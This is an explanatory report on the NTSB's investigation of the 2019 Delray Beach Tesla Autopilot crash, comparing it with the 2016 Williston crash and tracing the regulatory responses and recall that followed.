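# The NTSB investigation of the 2019 Delray Beach Tesla Autopilot crash

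## What happened at Delray Beach, and how closely did it repeat the 2016 Williston crash?

In the Delray Beach crash, on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 ran under a semitrailer on US Highway 441 in Palm Beach County, Florida, killing its driver, 50-year-old Jeremy Banner. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance features, about ten seconds before the crash. Joshua Brown had died near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016, when his Tesla Model S, also on Autopilot, ran under a truck crossing its path.

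The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, examined both crashes. In March 2020 it attributed Banner's death to the truck driver's failure to yield and Banner's inattention, and named Tesla's design and the federal regulator's inaction as contributing factors.

### Autopilot and where it is meant to work

Autopilot has two main features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car when it detects a slower vehicle ahead in the lane. Autosteer keeps the car centered in its lane. According to the NTSB's report on Williston, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a Model S driver could use the cruise control alone, but could turn on Autosteer only after the cruise control was running and the car had detected lane markings.

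Brown's car monitored its driver through steering-wheel torque, the turning force of the driver's hands, and could not directly check whether he was watching the road. The weight of hands resting on the wheel was enough to register. If the car detected no torque for long enough, it displayed a message to hold the wheel, then sounded a chime, then a louder chime and a final message. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed to a stop in its lane. Above 45 mph, the first message came after one to five minutes of hands-off driving, depending on conditions such as whether the car was following another vehicle.

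Autopilot is classed as Level 2 automation on the 0-to-5 scale published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver must always watch the road and be ready to take over. The automation becomes mainly responsible for monitoring the surroundings only at Level 3 and above.

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated system is the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to work, such as road type, speed range, weather and light. Tesla described Autosteer's domain in a notice that Banner had to accept before first using it. Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, a Florida appeals court opinion, quoted the notice as saying that Autosteer was for highways with a center divider, clean lane markings and "no cross-traffic". The last condition points to limited-access roads,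 which drivers enter and leave only by ramps. Tesla did not enforce that condition, so a driver could turn Autopilot on wherever the car found adequate lane markings.

### Two agencies with different jobs

Both the NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent teams to Delray Beach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal regulators investigating fatal Tesla Model 3 crash in Florida* (2019). NHTSA, part of the US Department of Transportation, sets vehicle safety standards, investigates possible defects and can order recalls. The NTSB is independent and has none of these powers. It determines the probable cause of an accident and issues recommendations, which it cannot enforce. A finding of probable cause does not assign legal liability, and federal law bars using an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident it covers.

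NHTSA and the NTSB examined different questions about the Williston crash. NHTSA opened a defect investigation in June 2016 into the design and performance of the car's automated systems. It closed the case the following January, having found no defect and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. The NTSB, which had learned of the crash through NHTSA's investigation, examined why the collision had happened and counted Autopilot's design among the contributing factors. These findings are compatible because a system can work as its maker intended and still let the driver stop paying attention.

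The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report with the early facts and, much later, a final report with the probable cause. For Delray Beach, it published the preliminary report on May 16, 2019, and the final one on March 19, 2020. After a fatal Tesla crash near Houston in June 2026, it promised a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one in 12 to 24 months, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

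### The crash on US 441

Banner, a father of three, was driving to work before dawn, according to Kushner's *Paint It Black*. He was heading south in the right lane of US 441. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* describes two southbound through lanes at the site, a left-turn lane for vehicles changing direction, and an earthen median separating the southbound and northbound lanes. Claims Journal (2019) reported a speed limit of 55 mph. The highway had the center divider that Tesla's notice called for, but it also had cross traffic from a private farm driveway that opened directly onto the southbound lanes and had a stop sign where it met the road.

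The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the fullest official account of the collision. At 6:17 a.m. a truck-tractor with a semitrailer came along the driveway from Banner's right. Its driver intended to cross the southbound lanes and turn left to go north. The truck slowed as it approached the stop sign but did not fully stop, and it pulled out across the highway at about 11 mph. Banner, traveling at 69 mph, neither braked nor steered away, and his car hit the left side of the trailer just behind its midpoint. The trailer sheared off the car's roof as the car passed underneath. The car then coasted for about 1,680 feet and stopped in the median. The truck driver was unhurt.

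Early accounts differed on whether the truck stopped at the stop sign. The trucking magazine Overdrive cited a report that the truck made a "brief stop" before starting its turn. The NTSB later found that the truck never fully stopped. That finding probably deserves more weight because the NTSB had video from a nearby surveillance camera and the Tesla's forward-facing camera.

For Banner's last actions, the most precise times come from Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020), a press account of the final report. A car at 69 mph covers about 101 feet every second. If Banner's car held that speed throughout, the times correspond to these distances:

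| Time before impact | Distance from impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 seconds | about 1,245 feet | Banner turns on Traffic-Aware Cruise Control |
| 9.9 seconds | about 1,000 feet | Banner turns on Autosteer |
| 7.7 seconds | about 780 feet | The period without detected steering-wheel torque begins |
| 0 | 0 | The car strikes the trailer at 69 mph |

According to Kuntz, Banner had set the cruise control at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit. The torque figure suggests that the car detected his hands for about two seconds after Autosteer came on, but not after that. A torque sensor cannot measure where he was looking. Some early coverage went slightly beyond the data. Levin (2019), in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*, wrote that Banner's hands "weren't on the steering wheel", but the NTSB had reported only that the car did not detect them there.

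The preliminary figures from May 2019 were slightly different. According to a summary in ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, the car was traveling at about 68 mph and came to rest about 1,600 feet from the impact. Banner had engaged Autopilot about 10 seconds before the collision, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for less than 8 seconds. Most of the differences are due to rounding. The 10-second figure matches when Autosteer came on and leaves out the 2.4 seconds on cruise control alone, and a change of 1 mph moves the distances in the table by less than 20 feet. The account of the truck's movement changed more, because the preliminary version had it slowing as it crossed the southbound lanes, while the final version had it slowing on its way to the stop sign and then crossing.

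### How Williston compares

Brown, a former Navy SEAL, was driving east on US Highway 27A on a clear afternoon. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes toward a local road. The Model S struck the right side of the trailer and lost its roof as it passed beneath. It traveled about 910 feet after the impact, going through a drainage culvert and two wire fences and hitting a utility pole. As at Delray Beach, the truck driver was unhurt. The Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield.

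| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Four-lane divided highway with cross traffic | Divided highway with cross traffic |
| Light | Afternoon daylight | Before dawn |
| Speed and limit | 74 mph in a 65 mph zone | 69 mph in a 55 mph zone |
| Truck's maneuver | Left turn from the oncoming side | Crossing from a driveway on the right to turn left |
| Time on Autopilot | 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip | About 10 seconds |
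| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes | Not detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
| Hands-off warnings | Seven messages, six followed by a chime | None |
| Braking before impact | None | None |

The two crashes were physically very similar. Each car was speeding on a divided highway that did not meet the conditions Tesla had described for Autosteer. In each case, a trailer was broadside across the car's lane, and neither the driver nor the car slowed down.

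Banner may have had less chance than Brown to see the truck in his path. At Williston, the NTSB calculated a line of sight of 1,132 feet, which gave Brown and the truck driver up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other. NHTSA's crash investigators agreed that Brown would have had a clear view of the truck and enough time to avoid it. Banner was driving in poorer light, and the speeds allow only a rough estimate of how long the truck was in his way. Brown's car hit the trailer about 45 feet behind the front of the tractor. If the Delray Beach truck had similar proportions and crossed at a steady 11 mph (16 feet per second), its front entered Banner's lane about three seconds before the impact, when his car was still nearly 300 feet away. An attentive driver could have seen the truck approaching the highway before that, but the margin was much smaller than Brown's.

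The largest difference is in how the two men had used Autopilot. Brown had it on for 37 minutes, most of his trip. In that time the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in total, and once went nearly six minutes between alerts without detecting them. It displayed the message to hold the wheel seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but it never sounded the second. His last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the collision. The car covered about 2.3 miles at that speed before it crashed.

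Banner turned on the system's two features one after the other, and the car hit the trailer within ten seconds of his turning on the second. Tesla said that he had not used Autopilot earlier in the journey, according to the BBC's *Tesla Model 3*. The statement covers only that drive, not how he usually used the car.

The NTSB nevertheless attributed both men's inattention to overreliance on automation. A long record of data on Brown showed a clear pattern of hands-off driving, though investigators could not establish what had distracted him. His family's lawyer told Fortune (2017) that reports of him watching a movie were "unequivocally false". For Banner, the NTSB had only a few seconds of comparable evidence from his final drive.

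The contrast also affects which remedies could have helped. Brown received repeated warnings, so a system that escalated sooner or locked him out after several alerts might have changed how he drove. Banner received none because, according to Tesla, his hands were off the wheel for too short a time, about eight seconds, to trigger one. Even the United Nations regulation that the NTSB cited in 2017 as a stricter approach would not have helped him, since it called for a first warning after 15 seconds. Restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would have prevented its use on both highways.

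## Why did neither the car nor the driver react, and what did the NTSB conclude?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the truck driver failed to yield the right of way and Banner, who was inattentive, did not react to the truck. It attributed his inattention to overreliance on automation. The agency also listed contributing factors: Autopilot's design "permitted disengagement by the driver", Tesla had not limited the system to the conditions it was built for, and NHTSA had not developed a way to verify that makers of Level 2 cars include such limits.

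Much of this wording comes from the Williston report, but the changes put more weight on Tesla. In 2017 the NTSB faulted a design that permitted Brown's "prolonged disengagement" and let him use the automation against Tesla's guidance. In 2020 it dropped the word "prolonged", which would hardly describe ten seconds of use. It also attributed the use of Autopilot on the wrong kind of road to Tesla's failure to limit where the system could be used. The criticism of NHTSA was also new, and Insurance Journal called it an "unusual step".

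The truck driver told investigators he should have been more careful at the stop sign, according to The Washington Post's *Inside the final seconds of a deadly Tesla Autopilot crash*, a reconstruction based on court records, video and the car's data log. He had made the same turn a dozen times. It was dark, and he thought he had plenty of time because the approaching cars looked farther away than they were. Banner's speed may have made that misjudgment worse, since a car 500 feet away arrives in 4.9 seconds at 69 mph, compared with 6.2 seconds at the 55 mph limit. The NTSB did not include speeding in the probable cause.

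### Why the car did not brake

Besides Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, the Model 3 had forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a likely frontal crash, and automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision. None of these systems responded to the truck.

According to passages of the final report quoted by Insurance Journal, Tesla said Autopilot's vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as it crossed. Tesla also said it had not designed collision warning or emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds.

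Systems that manufacturers developed mainly to prevent rear-end collisions have difficulty with crossing trailers. According to the NTSB's Williston report, the collision warning and emergency braking on Brown's Model S monitored the car's own lane for slow, stopped or decelerating vehicles ahead. The cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera could not classify as a vehicle, but only if the radar detected it too. A former Autopilot employee, speaking anonymously, told The Washington Post that a trailer seen from the side could appear to float 20 feet above the road, like an overpass, and that engineers were still working on the problem in 2021. This account suggests that the problem was difficult because a car that braked for every such shape would also brake for real overpasses.

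Other manufacturers' cars had the same limitation. After the Williston crash, NHTSA ran track tests on a Model S and a Mercedes C300, and neither responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none reported designing its emergency braking for such collisions through the 2016 model year. Banner's car was a 2018 model. The Associated Press reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said after Brown's death that radar would play a larger role in detecting objects. Any improvement did not prevent Banner's crash. Brown's car left no record of identifying the truck in its path, while Tesla's phrase "not consistently" implies that Banner's car detected the truck in its path some of the time.

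The limitation was common, which makes it harder to call the braking system defective but also means Tesla knew before 2019 that drivers could not count on Autopilot to stop for a crossing truck. That knowledge is central to the NTSB's case for keeping the system off roads with cross traffic.

### How much time Banner had

Since the car did not brake, only Banner could have prevented the collision once the truck pulled out. A stopping-distance calculation, which is not an NTSB finding, gives a rough idea of his chances.

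Suppose an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on dry pavement. At 69 mph, or 101 feet per second, the car travels about 152 feet before the brakes come on. It then needs about 227 feet to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). The total is about 380 feet, so to stop in time the driver must start reacting about 3.7 seconds before reaching the truck.

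This calculation again assumes that the truck moved at a steady 11 mph and that the impact was about 45 feet behind its front. It also assumes that the truck's front had to travel about 17 feet from the stop line to reach Banner's lane, because the NTSB's preliminary report describes a bicycle lane and a right-turn lane beside the through lanes.

| Event | Time before impact | Car's distance from impact |
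|---|---|---|
| Truck's front crosses the assumed stop line | about 4 seconds | about 400 feet |
| Driver must start reacting in order to stop | 3.7 seconds | 380 feet |
| Truck's front enters Banner's lane | about 3 seconds | nearly 300 feet |
| Brakes must come on, at 0.7 g | 2.2 seconds | 227 feet |

On these figures, a driver who saw the truck roll past the stop sign and reacted at once would have had just enough room to stop. A driver who waited until the truck entered his lane would have hit it at 40 to 45 mph. At the 55 mph limit, a driver who waited that long could still have stopped in time from where Banner's car was, because he would have needed only about 265 feet.

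The Washington Post reached a more favorable estimate, concluding that braking even 1.6 seconds before impact could have avoided the collision. The estimates differ because the Post counted from the moment the brakes came on, leaving out reaction time, and used track tests by the magazine Car and Driver that imply braking at nearly 1 g. Adding 1.5 seconds of reaction time raises the Post's estimate to 3.1 seconds before impact, about when the truck's front entered Banner's lane.

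The Post also found that the truck spanned both southbound lanes at 1.6 seconds. This roughly fits the assumed speed, at which the truck would have covered about 22 feet after entering the first lane. Its exact movement is still uncertain, and Banner had more time than the table suggests if the truck was speeding up from a slow roll, or less if it was slowing down. Darkness could also have slowed even an attentive driver's reaction.

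Tesla argued in court that it was "undisputed" that Banner "could have avoided the crash" if he had been paying attention, the Post reported. The calculation supports that claim for a driver who was already watching the truck at the stop sign, but the margin was small.

### Why the car did not warn him about his hands

Autopilot monitored Banner's attention by steering-wheel torque, which the NTSB had called a "poor surrogate" for engagement in 2017. Driving is mainly a visual task, and a hand on the wheel indicates little about where the driver is looking. The measure can also miss attention, because a driver may be watching the road with no hands on the wheel.

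The system's other weakness was its delay in warning drivers. In Brown's car, the first message could take five minutes to appear at highway speeds. A September 2016 software update cut that wait to two or three minutes and locked the driver out of Autosteer after three warnings. After the update, a driver who ignored the message still had another 15 seconds before the first chime.

Banner's car would have given its first warning much sooner, after about 25 seconds at his speed, according to DSHR's Blog's *Elon Musk* (2023), which quotes a figure the Post took from the NTSB investigation. A car at 69 mph travels nearly half a mile in that time. The 7.7 seconds without detected torque were far too short to trigger the first warning.

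Autosteer had been on for only 9.9 seconds, so the 15-second limit in the United Nations rule could not have run out either, even if Banner had never touched the wheel. In the stopping example, a useful warning had to come at least 3.7 seconds before impact, which meant within four seconds of the last detected torque. It would have had to come even sooner to give Banner time to notice it, look up and find the truck.

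A camera that tracks the driver's face or eyes can detect a driver looking away whether or not his hands are on the wheel. In 2017, the NTSB asked manufacturers for more effective ways to sense a driver's engagement, but did not specify cameras. It described several camera systems already on sale or planned, including Cadillac's Super Cruise, which used infrared light and a small camera on the steering column to track the driver's head position.

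Whether a camera would have saved Banner depends on where he was looking, which nobody knows, and how quickly the system responded. If he looked away as soon as the torque signal stopped, an alert within two or three seconds might have given him a chance. A camera might have helped more on earlier drives by discouraging any habit of looking away while Autopilot was on.

Later data suggest that the monitoring problem went well beyond this crash. NHTSA examined 956 reported crashes and excluded about half because they had insufficient data or were unrelated to its inquiry. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid or hit less hard. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering Autopilot and accepted that its controls "may be insufficient" in certain circumstances, according to NHTSA's *Additional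 Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

### Where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot

A limit based on road type would not have required the car to measure Banner's attention. Tesla's Autosteer notice specified highways with "no cross-traffic", and the NTSB found this stretch of US 441 "clearly outside" Autopilot's operational design domain, as The Washington Post reported. The car still let Banner turn Autopilot on.

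The NTSB's Williston report distinguished hard constraints, which the car enforces, from soft constraints, which are advice in the manual or on the screen. Tesla used both. Brown could not engage Autopilot unless he had fastened his seat belt. The car capped the cruise speed at 45 mph where it could not detect a speed limit, and at 5 mph over the limit on roads without a center divider. On the divided highway where he died, which the software treated as a "preferred" road, it would have allowed up to 90 mph. The advice to use Autosteer on limited-access roads was only a soft constraint.

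The car identified its road from GPS data, commercial maps and the speed signs its camera read, so that it could apply the speed rules. The NTSB reasoned that a car able to do this can also prevent its automation from being used on unsuitable roads. It considered such limits as important at Level 2 as at higher levels, because Level 2 systems can handle fewer situations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, had argued in 2016 that automated systems should enforce their own operating limits rather than rely on users to do it.

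NTSB board member Christopher Hart added in a concurring statement that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget or ignore it. He also found the manual's wording ambiguous. It allowed Autosteer on "highways and limited-access roads", and the road where Brown died was arguably a highway. The notice Banner accepted was clearer because it mentioned cross traffic directly, but it still left the decision to him.

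By 2019 General Motors already enforced a limit of this kind. David Friedman of Consumer Reports, a former acting head of NHTSA, told AP that the company's Super Cruise system worked only on divided highways with no turn lanes in the median. US 441 had a median turn lane at the crash site, so by his description Super Cruise would not have operated there.

Tesla has defended letting drivers decide where to engage Autopilot. In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, a response to reporting on another crash, the company said its data showed that customers were "far safer" when they had that choice, and that the system provided safety benefits on all classes of road when used properly. An overall benefit would not settle the NTSB's objection, because Autopilot could reduce crashes on average and still add risk at junctions where it cannot reliably detect a crossing truck.

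A road limit would have disabled Autosteer on US 441, but might not have prevented Banner's death. He could have been just as inattentive while steering himself, or while using cruise control alone if Tesla had left that available. Still, a driver who has to steer must look at the road at least some of the time, so the limit would probably have improved Banner's chances of surviving.

### Does ten seconds of use show overreliance?

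Tesla maintained that it had warned Banner about Autopilot's limits and that he was responsible for watching the road. According to Kuntz's summary of the company's argument in the lawsuit over his death, Tesla pointed to warnings in the owner's manual that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and could not detect all objects, especially above 50 mph. The manual also told drivers to be ready to act immediately and warned that failing to do so could result in serious injury or death. Tesla had also programmed the car to display a message about keeping hands on the wheel whenever a driver engaged Autosteer. If the message appeared as programmed on March 1, it came about two seconds before the car stopped detecting Banner's hands.

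The NTSB agreed that Banner should have been watching, and cited his inattention as part of the probable cause. Unlike Tesla, it did not consider warnings a sufficient safeguard. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Washington Post that drivers are responsible for understanding the technology's limits, but that some will assume a system is meant to work wherever it turns on.

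The evidence that Banner was inattentive is fairly strong, since he neither braked nor steered as a truck moved across both lanes in front of him. The evidence that overreliance caused his inattention is weaker. In Brown's case, the NTSB had evidence of 37 minutes of mostly hands-off driving. It also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that require passive vigilance. Such vigilance usually fades over minutes, so ten seconds is too short for this fading to explain Banner's behavior.

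He could instead have learned to trust Autopilot on earlier drives. The torque signal disappeared quickly, which supports this explanation. Tesla told AP that he took his hands off the wheel immediately after activating Autopilot, and a driver who does that may well be used to doing it. He may have turned the system on to attend to something else, which would also count as relying on it. But he could equally have been distracted before he turned it on, by something that would have taken his eyes off the road in any car.

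The ten seconds therefore make overreliance plausible, but they are weaker evidence of it than Brown's drive was. The criticism of Tesla for not restricting Autopilot by road type is better supported because it relies on the company's own description of where drivers should use Autosteer. Records of Banner's earlier trips could show whether he regularly drove with his hands off the wheel. Tesla gave investigators data covering the 42 hours before Brown's crash, but the NTSB's published summary of the Delray Beach investigation includes no comparable history for Banner.

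## Did Tesla and the federal regulator ignore the NTSB's earlier recommendations?

By October 2021, four years after the NTSB sent Tesla two recommendations about systems like Autopilot, the company had not formally replied to either. It had tightened Autopilot's checks on drivers, but still let them use the system on roads with cross traffic. NHTSA, which received a related recommendation, rejected it in 2018 and again in 2020. In 2021 it opened a defect investigation of Autopilot that led to a recall of about two million cars.

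### What the NTSB asked for in 2017

The NTSB adopted its Williston report on September 12, 2017, nearly 18 months before Banner's death. Three of the seven new recommendations in the NTSB report apply directly to the Delray Beach crash:

- H-17-41 asked manufacturers of Level 2 cars to build in safeguards that restrict the automation to the conditions they designed it for.
- H-17-42 asked the same manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether a driver is engaged and of alerting one who is not.
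- H-17-38 asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying that manufacturers had built in the safeguards described in H-17-41.

The manufacturers were Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. All six sold cars that used steering-wheel torque to monitor the driver's attention, so Tesla was not the only one with this weakness.

Under H-17-41, each manufacturer decides what conditions its system is designed for. A company can comply by blocking the system on unsuitable roads or by redesigning it to handle more of them. Tesla had done neither by the time of Banner's crash.

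### What Tesla did

On October 25, 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla was the only one of the six manufacturers that had not officially responded to recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-42. Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* reported that several of the others had replied quickly, and quoted her as dating the recommendations to September 28, 2017. IndustryWeek's *US officials slam Tesla over inaction on safety upgrades* reported that she was "deeply concerned" at Tesla's "inaction".

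Homendy was objecting to Tesla's decision to let owners request a trial version of Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance software. She wrote that Tesla was doing this without first addressing "the very design shortcomings" that had allowed three fatal crashes, according to *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021). She invited Musk to complete action on the recommendations "if you are serious about putting safety front and center" (Insurance Journal, 2021).

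Formally replying to a safety recommendation and making cars safer are separate steps, and a manufacturer can do either without the other. Tesla made changes relevant to H-17-42, though not all of them count as a response to it.

The September 2016 update shortened the wait for a first warning and introduced a lockout. The NTSB knew about these changes when it made its recommendations a year later, and still asked for more. Even after the update, a driver could go ten minutes without a warning at 8 to 45 mph on roads the software treated as "preferred". The lockout lasted an hour, but a driver could end it sooner by restarting the car.

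By March 2019, Tesla had reduced the wait at Banner's speed from at least two minutes to about 25 seconds. It probably did this after the NTSB's report, which describes the 2016 timings as current. The change was a substantial improvement, but the car still relied on steering-wheel torque. Tesla had also introduced driver-monitoring cameras by August 2021, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Resumes Inquisition of Tesla Autopilot* (2021). Tesla had therefore made partial progress on monitoring even if, as Homendy complained, it had not replied.

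Tesla made no comparable progress on H-17-41, and it is fair to say that the company ignored this recommendation. The 2016 update took account of whether a road was "preferred" when timing the warnings, but did not use that information to block Autosteer. Tesla had publicly defended letting drivers choose where to engage Autopilot, but it neither made that argument to the NTSB in a formal reply nor adopted the recommended limit.

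### Why NHTSA refused

On February 7, 2018, about a year before Banner's crash, NHTSA (2018) wrote to the NTSB that it had "no current plans" to develop a verification method. It referred instead to its voluntary guidance for automated vehicles, which focused on Levels 3 to 5, although NHTSA said manufacturers could apply parts of the guidance to any level.

NHTSA also promised to use its enforcement powers if it found a trend of safety defects or an incident in which a system "did not perform as designed". This did little to address the NTSB's concern, because Autopilot could perform as designed on a road Tesla had not designed it for, and a trend would emerge only after more crashes.

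NHTSA asked the NTSB to close H-17-38 as acceptably answered. The NTSB instead repeated the recommendation after a February 2020 hearing on a fatal March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. In that crash, a Tesla SUV on Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, a device that cushions impacts with a highway barrier. The NTSB also made four new recommendations to NHTSA. NHTSA (2020) answered the new recommendations in a letter of June 22, three months after the Delray Beach report listed NHTSA's inaction as a contributing factor.

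| Recommendation | The NTSB's request | NHTSA's reply in June 2020 | Status NHTSA wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-38 | Develop a way to verify limits on where Level 2 systems work | Complex, "potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the available technology | Closed |
| H-20-1 | Test collision avoidance against more obstacles, including crossing vehicles | Research under way | Open |
| H-20-2 | Evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse create an unreasonable risk | No defect investigation "warranted" so far | Closed |
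| H-20-3 and H-20-4 | Develop driver-monitoring standards, then require new Level 2 cars to meet them | Research and work with SAE International | Open |
| H-17-37, H-17-39 and H-17-40 | Define, record and report data on automated systems | Research and work on standards | Open |

NHTSA gave several reasons for rejecting H-17-38. It noted that a system's operational design domain has many dimensions, and it saw no practical possibility of "a single verification method" for every system and condition. A method covering every dimension would be hard to write, since light and weather vary continuously and may be hard for a car to measure. Road type is much easier to check because a map can show whether a highway has cross traffic, but NHTSA did not explain why it could not begin with road type alone.

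It did identify one difficulty with road limits. If a system works only on mapped roads, engineers cannot turn it on at a test track to examine how it handles speed or other challenges. Engineers could still use a track to check whether the car prevents the system from engaging away from approved roads, the safeguard that was missing at Delray Beach.

NHTSA also pointed out that Level 2 systems differ widely and that manufacturers can change them after sale through over-the-air updates. A test result could therefore go out of date quickly. But updates make safeguards easier to introduce, because a manufacturer can restrict which roads the system works on in cars that customers already own.

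The legal argument was more persuasive. US manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the law requires those standards to be objective and practicable. NHTSA would have needed a test that gave clear results for systems designed for different conditions. A rule holding each manufacturer to its own stated conditions might also encourage companies to state them broadly.

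But in H-17-38 the NTSB asked for a verification method, which did not have to be a safety standard. In its later investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA required Tesla and other manufacturers to supply engineering details about their systems' operational design domains, and compared the systems on the road. NHTSA could therefore check such limits without writing a standard. The investigation took 32 months, however, which supports NHTSA's warning about cost.

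All these reasons rested on NHTSA's view that a driver using a Level 2 system must remain fully attentive and can manage the conditions the system cannot. The NTSB doubted that drivers could do this reliably without better safeguards. NHTSA did not ignore the recommendation, but considered it and disagreed. Its reasons support rejecting a universal test more strongly than they support having no check on road type.

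### The investigation and recall

NHTSA opened a defect investigation of Autopilot on August 13, 2021, less than 14 months after telling the NTSB that none was warranted. NHTSA was responding to a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, not to the deaths of Brown and Banner. Krisher reported that the investigation covered 765,000 cars from model years 2014 to 2021. In June 2022, NHTSA expanded it to examine whether Autopilot weakened drivers' supervision of the car, a question close to the one the NTSB had raised in H-20-2.

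NHTSA closed its investigation on April 25, 2024. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), its closing report, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. These findings went well beyond its 2020 position that drivers were expected to stay engaged.

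The evidence came largely from reconstructions of what drivers could have seen. NHTSA had suitable data for 109 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path:

| How long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82 percent of the drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Many drivers therefore had more time than Banner probably did and still did not react. One of the fatal crashes was very similar to his. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y traveling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic struck the side of a turning tractor-trailer. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

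These figures do not establish whether driving with Autopilot is more or less dangerous than driving without it. Tesla received automatic data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deployed in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021. NHTSA based its case on how the crashes happened and on comparisons with other manufacturers' systems, not on a simple comparison of crash rates.

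Based on those comparisons, NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" that combined weak driver monitoring with a permissive system. Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the car too much.

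Tesla filed the recall, which covered 2,031,220 cars, on December 12, 2023. According to Digital Dealer, Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but had consented to a voluntary recall a week earlier. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent, as having received the remedy by the end of 2025.

### Would the remedy have helped at Delray Beach?

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes in the recall software. They included larger warnings, a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed the attention checks, and an optional setting that made it clearer when Autosteer had switched off. The change most relevant to Banner increased monitoring just after a driver engages Autopilot, which is when he crashed.

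The recall also addressed drivers' ability to use Autopilot off the highway, but did not remove it. Tesla stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that it had designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, except when the feature was working with its city-streets software. But the remedy NHTSA described was to check drivers' attention more strictly as the car approached traffic controls. At Delray Beach, the stop sign faced the truck, not Banner, so those checks might never have started.

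Tesla's own description was somewhat broader. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla promised additional checks whenever a driver used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways. That could have helped on US 441, but a check on the driver is still not the limit that H-17-41 called for.

On the day NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it opened another to assess whether the recall was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had already identified 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. In nine of them, the car had struck a vehicle, object or person in its path.

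In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Drivers had to turn on the optional setting themselves and could turn it off, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity and timing of the new checks that ran after Autopilot was engaged. In May 2024, NHTSA asked the company to explain these choices and why it had left other Autopilot updates out of the recall. The agency does not appear to have announced an outcome.

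### Where drivers can use Tesla's current systems

Tesla has since stopped selling Autopilot on new cars in the United States. In January 2026 it removed Autosteer from new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America and kept Traffic-Aware Cruise Control as standard, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Buyers who want automated steering must now pay $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Existing owners keep the features they bought, as Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot* noted, so where Autosteer works still matters for cars already on the road.

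Full Self-Driving changes how H-17-41 applies. In its recall report, Tesla treated the city-streets software as an exception to Autosteer's highway-only purpose, which suggests that the company meant the combined system for a much wider range of roads. If so, using it on a highway with cross traffic may be within its intended conditions. Safety then depends on whether the system can handle those roads and detect other conditions that it cannot handle.

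NHTSA is examining one such condition, poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) advanced a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis, a stage that can precede a recall. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either did not detect that conditions were impairing its cameras or did not alert the driver until just before impact. The software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

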